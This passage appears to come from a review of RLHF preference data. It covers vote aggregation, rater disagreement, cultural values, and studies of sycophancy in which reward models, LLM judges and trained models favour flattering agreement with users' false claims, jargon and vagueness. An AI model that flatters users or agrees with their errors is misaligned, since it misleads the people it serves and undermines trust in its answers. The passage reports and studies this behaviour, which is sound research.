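Treating each decision separately also ignores that the same parameters produce every reply, so a change that improves the model's answer to one prompt may worsen its answer to another. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons through a DPO run, measuring how badly the model ordered the preferred and rejected replies. The average error fell, but for 27% of the prompts the error was higher at the end than at the start. Some trade-offs are probably inevitable, and the comparisons don't show which prompts matter more.

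### Getting the missing information back

Changing the objective while keeping the same votes doesn't solve the Cambridge problem. Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with one that rewards variety, so that the model's replies match the proportions implied by the reward model. Their method brought two small models closer to those proportions. In the Cambridge example, it would produce the English plan 60% of the time and the question 40%, for an average value of 0.72. This keeps the minority preference from disappearing, but always asking would still have a higher average value.

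Nash learning from human feedback chooses a mix of replies that no other mix beats in a vote. Gölz and colleagues prove that its worst-case distortion is the lowest possible, but it can still do worse in a particular case than a method with a weaker guarantee. Here it would choose the English plan every time, even with the vague suggestion included, because the plan beats each alternative 60:40.

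Graded ratings can record how much better one reply is than another, which the vote does not. If raters scored the Cambridge replies by what they were worth and developers fitted the reward to those scores, the plan would get 0.6 and the question 0.9. But it is hard to get scores that mean the same thing across raters and requests. Whitfill and Slocum object to ordinary rating scales because a 5 isn't meaningfully five times as good as a 1, so they asked people how much they would pay to swap one reply for another.

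Five raters gave these amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of replies. They said naming an amount took about 6% to 10% longer than just choosing. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone, and using the amounts also led to better results on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard.

The amounts were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum put the raters on a common scale by dividing each rater's amounts by how much they varied. This keeps raters who name large amounts from dominating, but it also removes any real difference in how much two people have at stake. Whitfill and Slocum can accept this because they treat the preferences as those of a single developer. The method is therefore better suited to comparing how much a spelling error and a medical error matter than to weighing one group of users against another.

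A reward model can also estimate how much opinions of a reply vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues train one that gives each reply a range of possible values instead of a single number. In the Cambridge example, the plan would ideally get a wide range and the question a narrow one. A cautious developer could then choose the reply with the higher low-end value. But it's impossible to tell from a single 60:40 vote which of the two replies people disagree about, so the model has to learn that from comparisons with other replies.

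The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's data, which combine judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness. They used GPT-3.5 to relabel half of the comparisons by the other standard, so that the standard couldn't be inferred from the prompt. The model detected more unexplained variation when the two kinds of judgment were mixed. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher for 25% of prompts designed to elicit one. Scoring replies by the low end of their range of possible scores cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The researchers tested only reward models and didn't train an assistant on the scores.

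*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a similar rule, which subtracts the variance of a reply's reward, divided by $2\beta$, from its average reward. But that variance measures uncertainty about the reward, which is different from disagreement among people, since a developer could be quite certain that people disagree.

Another option is to give different people different replies. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, start with two equally common types of user, one who likes only the first of two replies and one who likes only the second. Any fixed policy has an average value of one half, but a model that can tell the types apart can give each user the reply they like. Their method learns from one comparison per user and works with overlapping groups. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the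 best fixed choice for the worst-served group was worth 1.08 times what their method delivered, compared with 1.28 times what Nash learning delivered.

For the Cambridge request, an assistant that knew the user lived in Boston could guess Massachusetts and write the right plan without asking. That would be worth 1, which is better than asking. But the groups have to carry information about what people want, and Brodkey and colleagues show that the worst-case limit is unchanged when they don't. The same person might also mean England in one conversation and Massachusetts in the next, so even with a detailed profile, the assistant might have to ask.

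## What the rankings reward: analyses of preference data

The Cambridge example started with a known value for each reply. Real preference data contain only prompts, replies and votes, so researchers have to infer what the raters liked from the votes. They describe each reply by features, such as length or politeness, and check which features predict the raters' choices.

### Working backwards from the votes

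The simplest check is to take every pair in which only one reply contains a bulleted list and count how often raters preferred the reply with the list. But replies with lists may also be longer or more thorough, and researchers can't tell from the count which of these features the raters cared about. They can use a regression to try to separate the features by estimating the effect of each one with the others held constant.

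Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran a regression of this kind on 15,000 pairs of replies. The pairs came from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the dataset that Bai and colleagues collected from Anthropic's crowdworkers. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a sum over features in place of the gap between two rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

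Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A has more of feature $i$ than reply B, −1 if it has less, and 0 if the two are about equal. The regression estimates $\alpha_i$, the effect of feature $i$, from the votes. If politeness had an effect of 0.2 and conciseness 0.1, a reply that was more polite but less concise than its rival, and otherwise equal, would have a sum of 0.1 and win about 52.5% of the time.

The dataset had no labels for features such as politeness. The researchers used Claude 2 to generate possible features, merged those that overlapped, and used GPT-4 to label which reply in each pair had more of each feature. The analysis used 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy, humour, structure and how well a reply matches the user's beliefs.

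With these features, the regression predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices on 1,000 pairs it hadn't seen. Guessing would get 50%, and a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data gets about 72%. A short list of readable features therefore predicts the raters' choices about as well as a large network does. The network may still rely on different features, since two predictors with similar accuracy can be right about different pairs.

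No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though an authoritative tone was more predictive in some versions of the analysis. Truthful replies were also more likely to be preferred. Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, then leaving out one feature at a time, and the main trends held.

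"Matching the user's beliefs" covers both satisfying a user's preferences and agreeing with her mistakes, and the regression can't show how much of the effect comes from each. GPT-4 labeled which reply agreed better with the human's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", once for those the human stated and once for those the human implied. If a vegetarian asks for a dinner recipe, a lentil stew matches her preferences better than a roast chicken does, and it is also the better reply. If she says that sound travels through a vacuum, a reply that agrees with her also counts as matching her beliefs.

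### Convincing errors

Sharma and colleagues also tested the harmful kind of agreement directly. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that the sun is yellow when seen from space. For each one, a model wrote two replies to a user who believed it. One reply corrected the user and explained why. The other agreed with the user as convincingly as possible. To get this second reply, the researchers generated 4,096 attempts and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers then compared each pair.

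The crowdworkers tended to choose the correction, but did so less reliably for harder misconceptions, meaning those that Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true.

None of the raters had written the user's message, and they weren't allowed to look anything up. The experiment therefore measures how well a third party can tell a sound argument from a persuasive bad one. A user who holds the belief may be easier to please. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that people trusted and preferred sycophantic models.

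The reward model used to train Claude 2 learned from human judgments of helpfulness and machine judgments of harmlessness. For 95% of the misconceptions, it preferred the sycophantic reply to a bare correction, which told users they were wrong without saying why. Part of that preference may be for a reply with some content. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually preferred it, although for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the sycophantic reply 45% of the time.

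A reward model that makes such mistakes also makes them when it selects replies. The researchers told a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 replies to each misconception, and had the reward model pick the best. Its selections reduced sycophancy overall, but for the hardest misconceptions it still picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. A judge that always preferred the truth would have picked one about 25% of the time, presumably when none of the 4,096 replies corrected the user.

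### Was the agreement warranted?

The vegetarian's recipe and the vacuum need separate treatment. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta Superintelligence Labs, 2026) attempts this by counting agreement as sycophantic only where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

The grader is a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It picks out the claims in a user's message and labels each one, for example as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable. It then rates how far the reply goes along with each claim, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation.

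The researchers applied it to human comparisons from HH-RLHF, the public voting site Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study diverse values. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four replies. After the researchers dropped conversations in which the user made no claim, 41,783 remained. They split the four-way choices into pairs so that they could compare the datasets.

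The main result for each dataset is the gap between how often the preferred reply was more agreeable than the rejected one and how often it was less agreeable. In HH-RLHF, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The two replies were equally agreeable in the other 39.6%.

| Claims in the user's message | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
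|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

Ties were the most common outcome in every dataset, at 52% of pairs in Chatbot Arena and 70% in Community Alignment. Among the remaining pairs, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment.

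Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that this weakens the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because raters like agreement. The gap is often largest where the user is right, and raters should reward agreement with a correct claim. HH-RLHF fits this reading fairly well, since its gap is much smaller for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones.

Chatbot Arena fits it badly. Its largest gap in the table is for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as a user saying that a negligent landlord deserves a string of fake reviews. For these claims, voters leaned towards the reply that agreed with the user even more than they did when the user was right.

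The researchers include every breakdown with more than 100 comparisons but give no margins of error. For a breakdown with about 100 comparisons, half of them tied, the margin would be about 14 points either way. The Arena figure for invalid moral claims would still be distinguishable from zero with that margin, but the true gap behind Community Alignment's −2.3 could easily be zero or slightly positive. Among Community Alignment's annotators in the United States, the gap for invalid factual claims was +10.1, on 375 comparisons, so that dataset doesn't consistently penalise unwarranted agreement either.

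The grader also flagged replies that agreed with the user inappropriately or challenged a user who was right. In 10.9% of Chatbot Arena pairs, only the preferred reply agreed inappropriately, and in 8.8% only the rejected one did. In 2.2% of pairs, only the preferred reply challenged a user who was right, and in 6.3% only the rejected one did. In all three datasets, raters penalised unwarranted pushback more than they rewarded unwarranted agreement, though the two effects were nearly equal in HH-RLHF.

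A reward model could therefore learn to favor agreement from votes that were mostly reasonable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if a dataset is full of valid claims, raters may favor agreement for the right reason, but a model trained on their votes may still learn a broad association between agreeing and scoring well. The model would then tend to agree even when the user is wrong.

The gap also varied with the user's manner. In Chatbot Arena, it was +21.8 when the user was right and seemed closed to disagreement, compared with +13.4 when the user was right and seemed open to it. When the user was wrong but open to criticism, the gap was −3.5, so voters very slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. Arena voters judge replies to their own messages, and some apparently want the correction they ask for. Moving from low to high stakes for a wrong answer roughly doubled the gap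 in Chatbot Arena, from 7.8 to 16.3, but cut it from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

### How far to trust the grader

All these figures depend on a language model grader, which judged what the user claimed, whether the claim was true, and how the reply treated it. Three of the authors labelled 299 replies for inappropriate agreement, and the grader matched their majority on 275. In the other 24, the grader found inappropriate agreement where the majority didn't. The grader also matched expert labels on 92 of 99 further examples.

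Graders agreed much less on the preference data itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro re-grade many of the same pairs. Any two of the three graders gave the same verdict on which reply was more agreeable, or called it a tie, for only 54% to 61% of pairs. Of the replies that all three graded, the original grader flagged 42.1% for inappropriate agreement, while Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 30.6%.

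The overall gaps still appeared with all three graders, ranging from 7.1 to 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, from 8.6 to 10.2 in Chatbot Arena and from 1.5 to 3.4 in Community Alignment. If the graders' mistakes were unrelated to which reply won, they would mostly shrink the gaps, so the true gaps may be somewhat larger. The re-grading covered only the overall gaps, so the breakdown by type of claim, including the striking Arena result, depends on a single grader.

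Errors that the grader shares with human raters are a bigger worry than random mistakes. If the grader labels a false claim valid, it counts agreement with that claim as appropriate. Crowdworkers were least reliable on the misconceptions in the earlier experiment that Claude 2 rated as quite likely to be true. If raters and the grader both accept a false claim, this analysis would count the raters as correctly rewarding a true one.

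### Comfort and hedging

Many requests contain no claim that anyone could check. If someone asks how to stop worrying about unanswered texts, for example, an assistant can flatter them without saying anything false.

In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) try to capture this with the sociological notion of face, the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. They call an assistant socially sycophantic if it protects the user's face too much, by praising her or by avoiding any challenge. To see what preference data reward, they compared the preferred and rejected replies to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three datasets (PRISM, UltraFeedback and LMSYS-Chat-1M), using GPT-4o to label the replies for four behaviours.

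The preferred replies offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, such as hedges and gentle suggestions. Cheng and colleagues found no clear difference in the other two behaviours, which concern content more than wording. One is suggesting only ways to cope or think differently when the user could change the situation. The other is accepting a questionable premise, for example by giving tips on courage when a skateboarder who was nearly hit by a car asks how to become more fearless, instead of suggesting that the fear is reasonable.

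The published version, *ELEPHANT*, also concludes that preference datasets reward social sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that it covers four datasets and that the differences between winning and losing replies are small. Even if winning replies show this behavior more often, they aren't necessarily excessive. Some people who ask for advice are upset, and a reply that acknowledges this before getting to the point may well be better.

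### Length, lists and jargon

*A Long Way to Go* (2023), an early analysis of length by Prasann Singhal and colleagues, found that longer replies tended to win in preference data, and that training a model on a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF gave over SFT. This makes the improvement weaker evidence that RLHF produces better answers.

Raters who prefer a longer reply may prefer it for what the extra words contain. Testing whether length itself matters requires changing the length while keeping the content the same. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length and four other features: list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

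The researchers had a language model rewrite a reply to add much more of one feature. For jargon, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure might become one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". The model then rewrote the result to take the feature out again, so that both versions had been through a rewrite. People compared 100 pairs for each feature, with three judgments per pair and the majority deciding. The researchers then compared these choices with those of four reward models and three general-purpose models acting as judges.

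People and reward models agreed most about lists. The reward models and general-purpose judges, taken together, chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, so people evidently liked the lists too.

The reward models chose the jargon-heavy or vague version far more often than people did. They disagreed with the human majority on over half of these pairs, which is worse than chance.

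On sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but frequently for different pairs. For example, if people preferred the flattering version for 50 of 100 questions and a reward model preferred it for the other 50, both would choose flattery half the time but disagree about every question. The general-purpose judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Models of this kind supply the preferences in many datasets, so those datasets may favor flattery more than people do.

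Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions, while the reward model tended to score them higher. Some of this disagreement must come from variation in the human judgments, since another panel of three people wouldn't reproduce every majority verdict.

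The reward models probably learned part of this from their training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the four models. When only one reply had a list, that reply won 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. The slight preference for jargon might only reflect that experts use technical terms and also tend to be right. But if jargon is easier for a reward model to detect than expertise, the model can learn to favor jargon more consistently than the training data does.

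The researchers also tried to reduce the models' preference for exaggerated versions by retraining the reward models with added pairs in which the exaggerated version is marked as worse. Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between how often people and models chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, stayed about the same. The method works only for features that developers already know they want to discourage.

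Assertiveness is harder to correct because it affects people's judgment of the facts. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had models produce more and less assertive text, and found that annotators noticed fewer of the factual errors in assertive text. A rater who marks down inaccurate replies can therefore reward a confident tone without meaning to. This may partly explain the effect of authoritativeness that Sharma and colleagues found.

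In all these studies, the researchers decided in advance which features to look for. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), by Rajiv Movva and colleagues, instead extracts features automatically from the replies and describes them in words. Across seven datasets, a few features accounted for most of what a larger model could predict about the votes. Whether a feature won or lost votes depended on the dataset, so a finding about "human preferences" from one dataset may not hold for another. Reddit users, for example, liked jokes and an informal tone, while the annotators of HH-RLHF and PRISM tended to vote against them.

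### When the bias comes from the instructions

A model that acts as a judge can also favour agreement because of its instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by asking Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for 20 values, such as empathy, courtesy and mentorship. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics came close to requiring it. The supportiveness rubric rewarded replies that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric favoured replies that avoid contentious corrections even when the user has the facts wrong.

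For each value, the researchers trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, one with a judge that followed this rubric and one with a judge that followed an opposite rubric. They used reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps, on prompts from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. They then sent each copy 3,328 messages written to tempt an assistant into agreeing with a false or distorted claim. A grader that hadn't seen the rubrics scored the answers.

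The copies trained to value traits such as supportiveness and courtesy agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, and their opposites did so 36.9% of the time. A neutral judge gave 37.9%. The difference is small, but it had the same direction for all 20 values and was still growing when training stopped. It was 0.3 points after 10 steps and 1.7 after 500. Supportiveness had the largest effect, at 6 points.

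The researchers picked the 20 values because a preliminary test suggested they would cause trouble. When they picked 20 values at random, the effect went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that an innocent-sounding rubric can teach a model to agree too much, but it used one small model and is weak evidence of how often this happens in commercial training.

Information about the user may also cause sycophancy, in addition to rankings and rubrics. In the same study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message and sent it to 14 released models, without any further training. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. An assistant's memory of a user may therefore make it too agreeable, as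 its training may. The effect in real use may be smaller, because the profiles were synthetic and probably more revealing than what an assistant usually knows about a person.

### The reasons raters give

Researchers can also ask raters why they chose a reply. HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset Nvidia released in 2024, includes raters' written reasons for their choices. Such reasons can seem to contradict the regressions. Raters might write almost entirely about accuracy and completeness, while a regression on the same votes finds that flattery and presentation mattered.

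Both could be right, partly because the effects in the regressions are small. Suppose the reply that better matches the user's beliefs wins 56 comparisons in 100 instead of 50, other things being equal. The feature then changes the outcome of 6 comparisons in 100, and a smaller share across the whole dataset because many pairs don't differ in this respect. With 15,000 pairs, a regression can detect an effect of that size even if almost no rater would mention the feature.

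Raters may also be unaware of what influenced them. Someone who already believes a claim will tend to find a reply that repeats it accurate, and will give accuracy as the reason for their choice. A confident tone can hide errors, as in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, and the rater will again cite accuracy. A longer reply looks more complete, and often is. In each case, the rater would sincerely give a reason that an analyst would classify as substance.

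The regressions can also mislead. If longer replies win because they cover more of the question, a study that measures length but not coverage will attribute the whole effect to length. In that case, the raters who cited completeness would have explained their preferences better than the regression does.

Nvidia's raters and Anthropic's crowdworkers also judged different replies, and the crowdworkers had very little guidance. Having to write down a reason might make raters more careful, so the two datasets could reward somewhat different things. One way to separate these explanations would be to have the same raters judge pairs of replies that differ in only one feature, like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, and explain each choice.

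### What the votes cannot show

A feature can predict votes without causing them. Sharma and colleagues could check how the estimates changed when they left out a feature they had measured, but they couldn't do this for features they had never thought of. Controlled rewrites give better evidence of causation, although the rewriting model may change more than the intended feature. For example, adding jargon to a reply may also make it harder to follow, and it is then unclear whether people disliked the jargon or the difficulty.

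The votes also don't show what a model will learn from them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the human preference datasets without training a model on them. A reward model can exaggerate a slight preference in the data, as seems to have happened with jargon, or fail to learn it.

For dialogue, the most serious limitation is that votes cover only the replies raters saw. The 23 features in the regression by Sharma and colleagues don't include asking the user a question. The Meta scale places clarifying questions between a soft challenge and a neutral reply, so a question counts as less agreeable than a plain answer. If raters choose the plain answer because they want one immediately, the analysis counts this as a preference for agreement. The published gaps don't separate the two preferences, and the grader also tended to confuse clarifying questions with neutral replies.

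Shaikh and colleagues found that questions are rare in the preferred replies of UltraFeedback, where a model ranked the replies. The judge may have ranked replies with questions lower, or few of the replies may have contained questions to begin with. We can't tell which from the preferred replies alone, because questions may be just as rare in the rejected ones.

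## Whose rankings: differences among raters and the values they carry

A rater choosing between two replies can make a value judgment without meaning to. Suppose someone writes that they are struggling with a loss. One reply hopes that their faith will bring them strength, and the other says that healing takes time. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, use this example to show that two groups of users may want different replies. A rater who picks the second may just find it more tactful. But if most raters pick replies like it, the model learns to leave religion out, even when the user is a believer.

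### The first raters

OpenAI hired its roughly 40 InstructGPT contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a demographic survey, about three quarters were under 35 and nearly nine in ten had a degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Anthropic relied mainly on US-based workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and at one stage about 20 people had produced some 80% of its data.

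Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 50 papers that used human feedback to steer large language models and found that almost all relied on paid crowdworkers. They also criticise the field for often assuming that preferences are stable and universal.

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, where random choices would agree on 50%. OpenAI had selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers, but a second group that hadn't taken the screening test agreed 77% of the time, so the selection doesn't seem to explain the figure. At Anthropic, which gave raters much less guidance, researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time.

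These rates don't show why people disagree. Raters would agree 73% of the time if every pair had a clearly better reply and each rater missed it 16% of the time, or if they agreed perfectly on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the rest. Collecting more votes on each pair would reveal the better reply in the first case, but would only confirm that people want different things in the second. To save money, OpenAI collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons, so most of its data can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

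### Why raters disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual votes behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose creators had released only combined labels. Three to five raters judged each pair of replies. The researchers called a pair divided if raters preferred different replies and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. By this standard, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided.

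The researchers then read samples of divided pairs and looked for the causes. A pair could have several. These are the causes that applied to at least 10% of divided pairs in either dataset:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
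| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

The researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, so the percentages are rough, but careless raters appear to be a fairly small part of the problem. Better checking would mainly help with errors, which some raters miss and others consider minor.

Length was the most common cause of disagreement among raters in both datasets. Longer replies tend to win overall, but many people may still want a short answer.

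The unclear requests resemble the Cambridge example. One user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server." In one reply, the assistant described itself as a reliable database, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Each reply fits a reasonable reading of the request, so raters who read it differently can choose different replies and both be correct.

The list has no category for moral or political values. Disagreements about refusals come closest, because raters have to decide what an assistant should discuss. The two datasets consist mostly of everyday requests, so they may contain few pairs that would reveal differences in these values.

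### What raters read

Some raters may also choose without reading both replies in full. de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, tested this by blurring the text so people had to move the mouse over words to read them. They showed 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF to 300 people, with three people judging each pair.

Raters rarely skipped words at the start of a reply but skipped more towards the end. They skipped roughly 40% more in the reply they rejected than in the one they chose. In 54% of trials they reread something, most often the reply they went on to choose. Raters therefore often seem to choose by forming an early impression and then checking the reply they favour.

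Raters who skip text may still choose well, because they can often tell from the first few lines that a reply is poor. Raters who agreed with each other had read about the same share of the words as those who disagreed. Those who agreed reread more often, while those who disagreed switched between the two replies more often, probably because they were unsure. The blurring makes reading slower and less natural, which may have encouraged raters to skip text.

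The skipping could matter for dialogue, though, because assistants often end a reply with a follow-up question. If raters stop reading before they reach it, their votes contain little information about whether the question was good.

### Split votes in a reward model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that reward models often give two replies quite different rewards when raters are evenly split between them, even though the rewards should be similar. They trained one reward model to predict HelpSteer2's combined helpfulness scores, which run from 1 to 5. It scored the two replies 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on the better one. The average gap was still 1.34 points when some raters strongly preferred one reply and others strongly preferred the other, and 0.86 points when most raters considered the pair tied.

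If detailed replies usually win, a reward model will probably score a detailed reply highly even when half the raters wanted a short one. Training on every individual vote didn't solve this. When the researchers used small gaps between two replies' scores to guess which pairs had divided raters, they did slightly worse than chance.

They had more success with reward models that predict a range of scores. Given one pair of replies that divided raters and one that raters agreed on, their best version picked out the divided pair about 65% of the time, with slightly lower accuracy at predicting which reply raters preferred. They also tested the earlier method from Siththaranjan and colleagues, which found divided pairs with some success but predicted the preferred reply correctly only 53% to 57% of the time. Developers could use such models to find split votes and handle them separately, though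 at 65% accuracy the models would still make many mistakes.

Language models acting as judges also tend to pick a winner even when raters disagree. On MultiPref, a judge rated one reply better in 73.1% of the pairs on which raters agreed and in 73.8% of the pairs on which they were divided. For unclear requests, a judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to replies that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to replies that asked for clarification, though both kinds seem reasonable. Preference data from such a judge would favour long answers over clarifying questions.

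### How preferences vary with people and topics

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) built *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to find differences among raters that everyday requests may hide. In late 2023, they recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries, including UK and US samples that roughly matched the census. The participants still skewed white, Western and educated.

Each participant first described their background and what they wanted from a language model, then had about six conversations with models. Two conversations could be about anything, two had to be about something important to the participant, and the rest had to be about something controversial. In each conversation, participants rated up to four replies to their opening message on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued with the model they had rated highest. The study covered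 21 models, all instructed to keep their replies to about 50 words.

Participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should match their values, with an average rating of 54 and answers spread widely on both sides. So people may differ both in their values and in whether they want an assistant to reflect them.

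The ranking of the models also depended on who was asking and what they asked about. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well on controversial topics but poorly when people could talk about anything, and Claude 2 did the opposite. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, while a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. Some of these differences must be chance, since rankings based on only 100 people varied a lot. People also choose different topics, which makes it hard to separate their preference for a model from the effect of the topic. But even when people with different backgrounds asked nearly the same question, such as "Does God exist?", they rated the replies differently.

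Replies that ended in a question mark scored somewhat higher than comparable replies that didn't, which is evidence that raters don't simply dislike questions. One participant complained that the model hadn't asked any questions, adding that "a conversation is a back and forth". However, the paper's example of a closing question is an offer to say more, which doesn't help the model work out what the user meant. The replies were also short, so raters were more likely to see the closing question than in a long answer.

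### The replies on offer

A varied group of raters can express their differences only if the replies differ in ways they care about. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested whether replies differ in these ways by surveying 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited samples that matched each country's population on characteristics such as age, gender and education.

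The survey used 60 everyday requests, such as asking for travel tips or help with writing, and each person saw 20 of them. For each request, people chose among a default reply from a Llama model and three replies the researchers had prepared. Two of the prepared replies took opposite sides on a value, and the third was balanced. Most of the requests concerned one of two contrasts from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first is between secular, rational values and traditional, religious ones. The second is between self-expression, which emphasizes personal autonomy, and survival, which emphasizes economic and physical security.

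In every country, the average person was close to balanced, but individuals varied in all directions. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models from various developers. In English, almost all of the models' average scores were on the secular and self-expression side. By the researchers' measure, this range covered 41% of people's scores.

Each person's score on a contrast comes from only about seven requests, so some of the spread among people would probably appear even if they had chosen replies at random. The 41% therefore isn't a reliable estimate of how many people the models serve. The finding about the models themselves is stronger. The researchers drew sets of four replies from one model at a time, about as many as raters usually see. Averaged across the models, about 85% of these sets contained no traditional reply. For survival values, the figure was 70%.

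To see what this does to training, the researchers had GPT-4o read replies to the PRISM prompts and pick whichever better matched a chosen value, for example the more traditional one. They then tuned Llama models on those picks. This barely moved the models towards the chosen value, even when the replies came from PRISM's 21 models. The researchers then prompted one model to write four replies at once that represented diverse values. Training on picks from these sets worked far better, and the tuned models beat the originals on the chosen value in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. The judge applied the same standard throughout, so the difference came from the available replies.

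The researchers used this way of writing replies to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least 10 people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, which reveals real disagreements among raters that could not be seen with one rater per prompt. Raters also explained 44% of their choices in writing.

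The experiment concerned cultural values, but raters can't vote for a clarifying question either if every candidate reply answers straight away.

### Values in the data and in the models

For *Value Imprint* (2024), Ike Obi and colleagues looked for values directly in three preference datasets, including HH-RLHF. They used a taxonomy of human values to label 6,501 preferences, then trained a classifier to label the rest. Values related to knowledge and information were the most common in all three datasets, and wellbeing, justice and rights were the least. This partly reflects what people ask assistants for. A reply to a recipe request has little reason to mention justice, so a low count doesn't mean that raters preferred replies without it.

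Other studies test the finished models. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, compared models' answers to US opinion poll questions with those of demographic groups. Some models tuned on human feedback leaned left, and the answers poorly represented people over 65. The models were from the GPT-3 generation, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024), by Michael Ryan, William Held and Diyi Yang, compared models before and after training steps that included preference tuning. The training improved performance in several languages but created disparities between dialects of English.

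The survey behind Community Alignment is more recent and used written replies instead of multiple-choice answers. It suggests that raters are only part of the explanation. The 21 models came from many developers, who presumably didn't all use the same raters, yet the models expressed similar values in English. The text they learned from, the written guidelines, or training on each other's output could also have made them similar. Some of the models gave more traditional replies in Hindi, which suggests that they had learned other values but didn't express them by default.

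### What a broader pool can fix

A broader pool of raters does correct for missing groups. In a simple simulation, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues let a small group choose one model for everyone, based on the group's average ratings, then checked how much the rest of the population liked that model. Larger representative groups mostly chose better than smaller ones. When only men chose, the result tended to be worse for everyone else. When 100 white Americans chose, the population as a whole liked the model at least as much as one chosen by a representative 100, but non-white participants liked it less, which the population average alone would not have shown.

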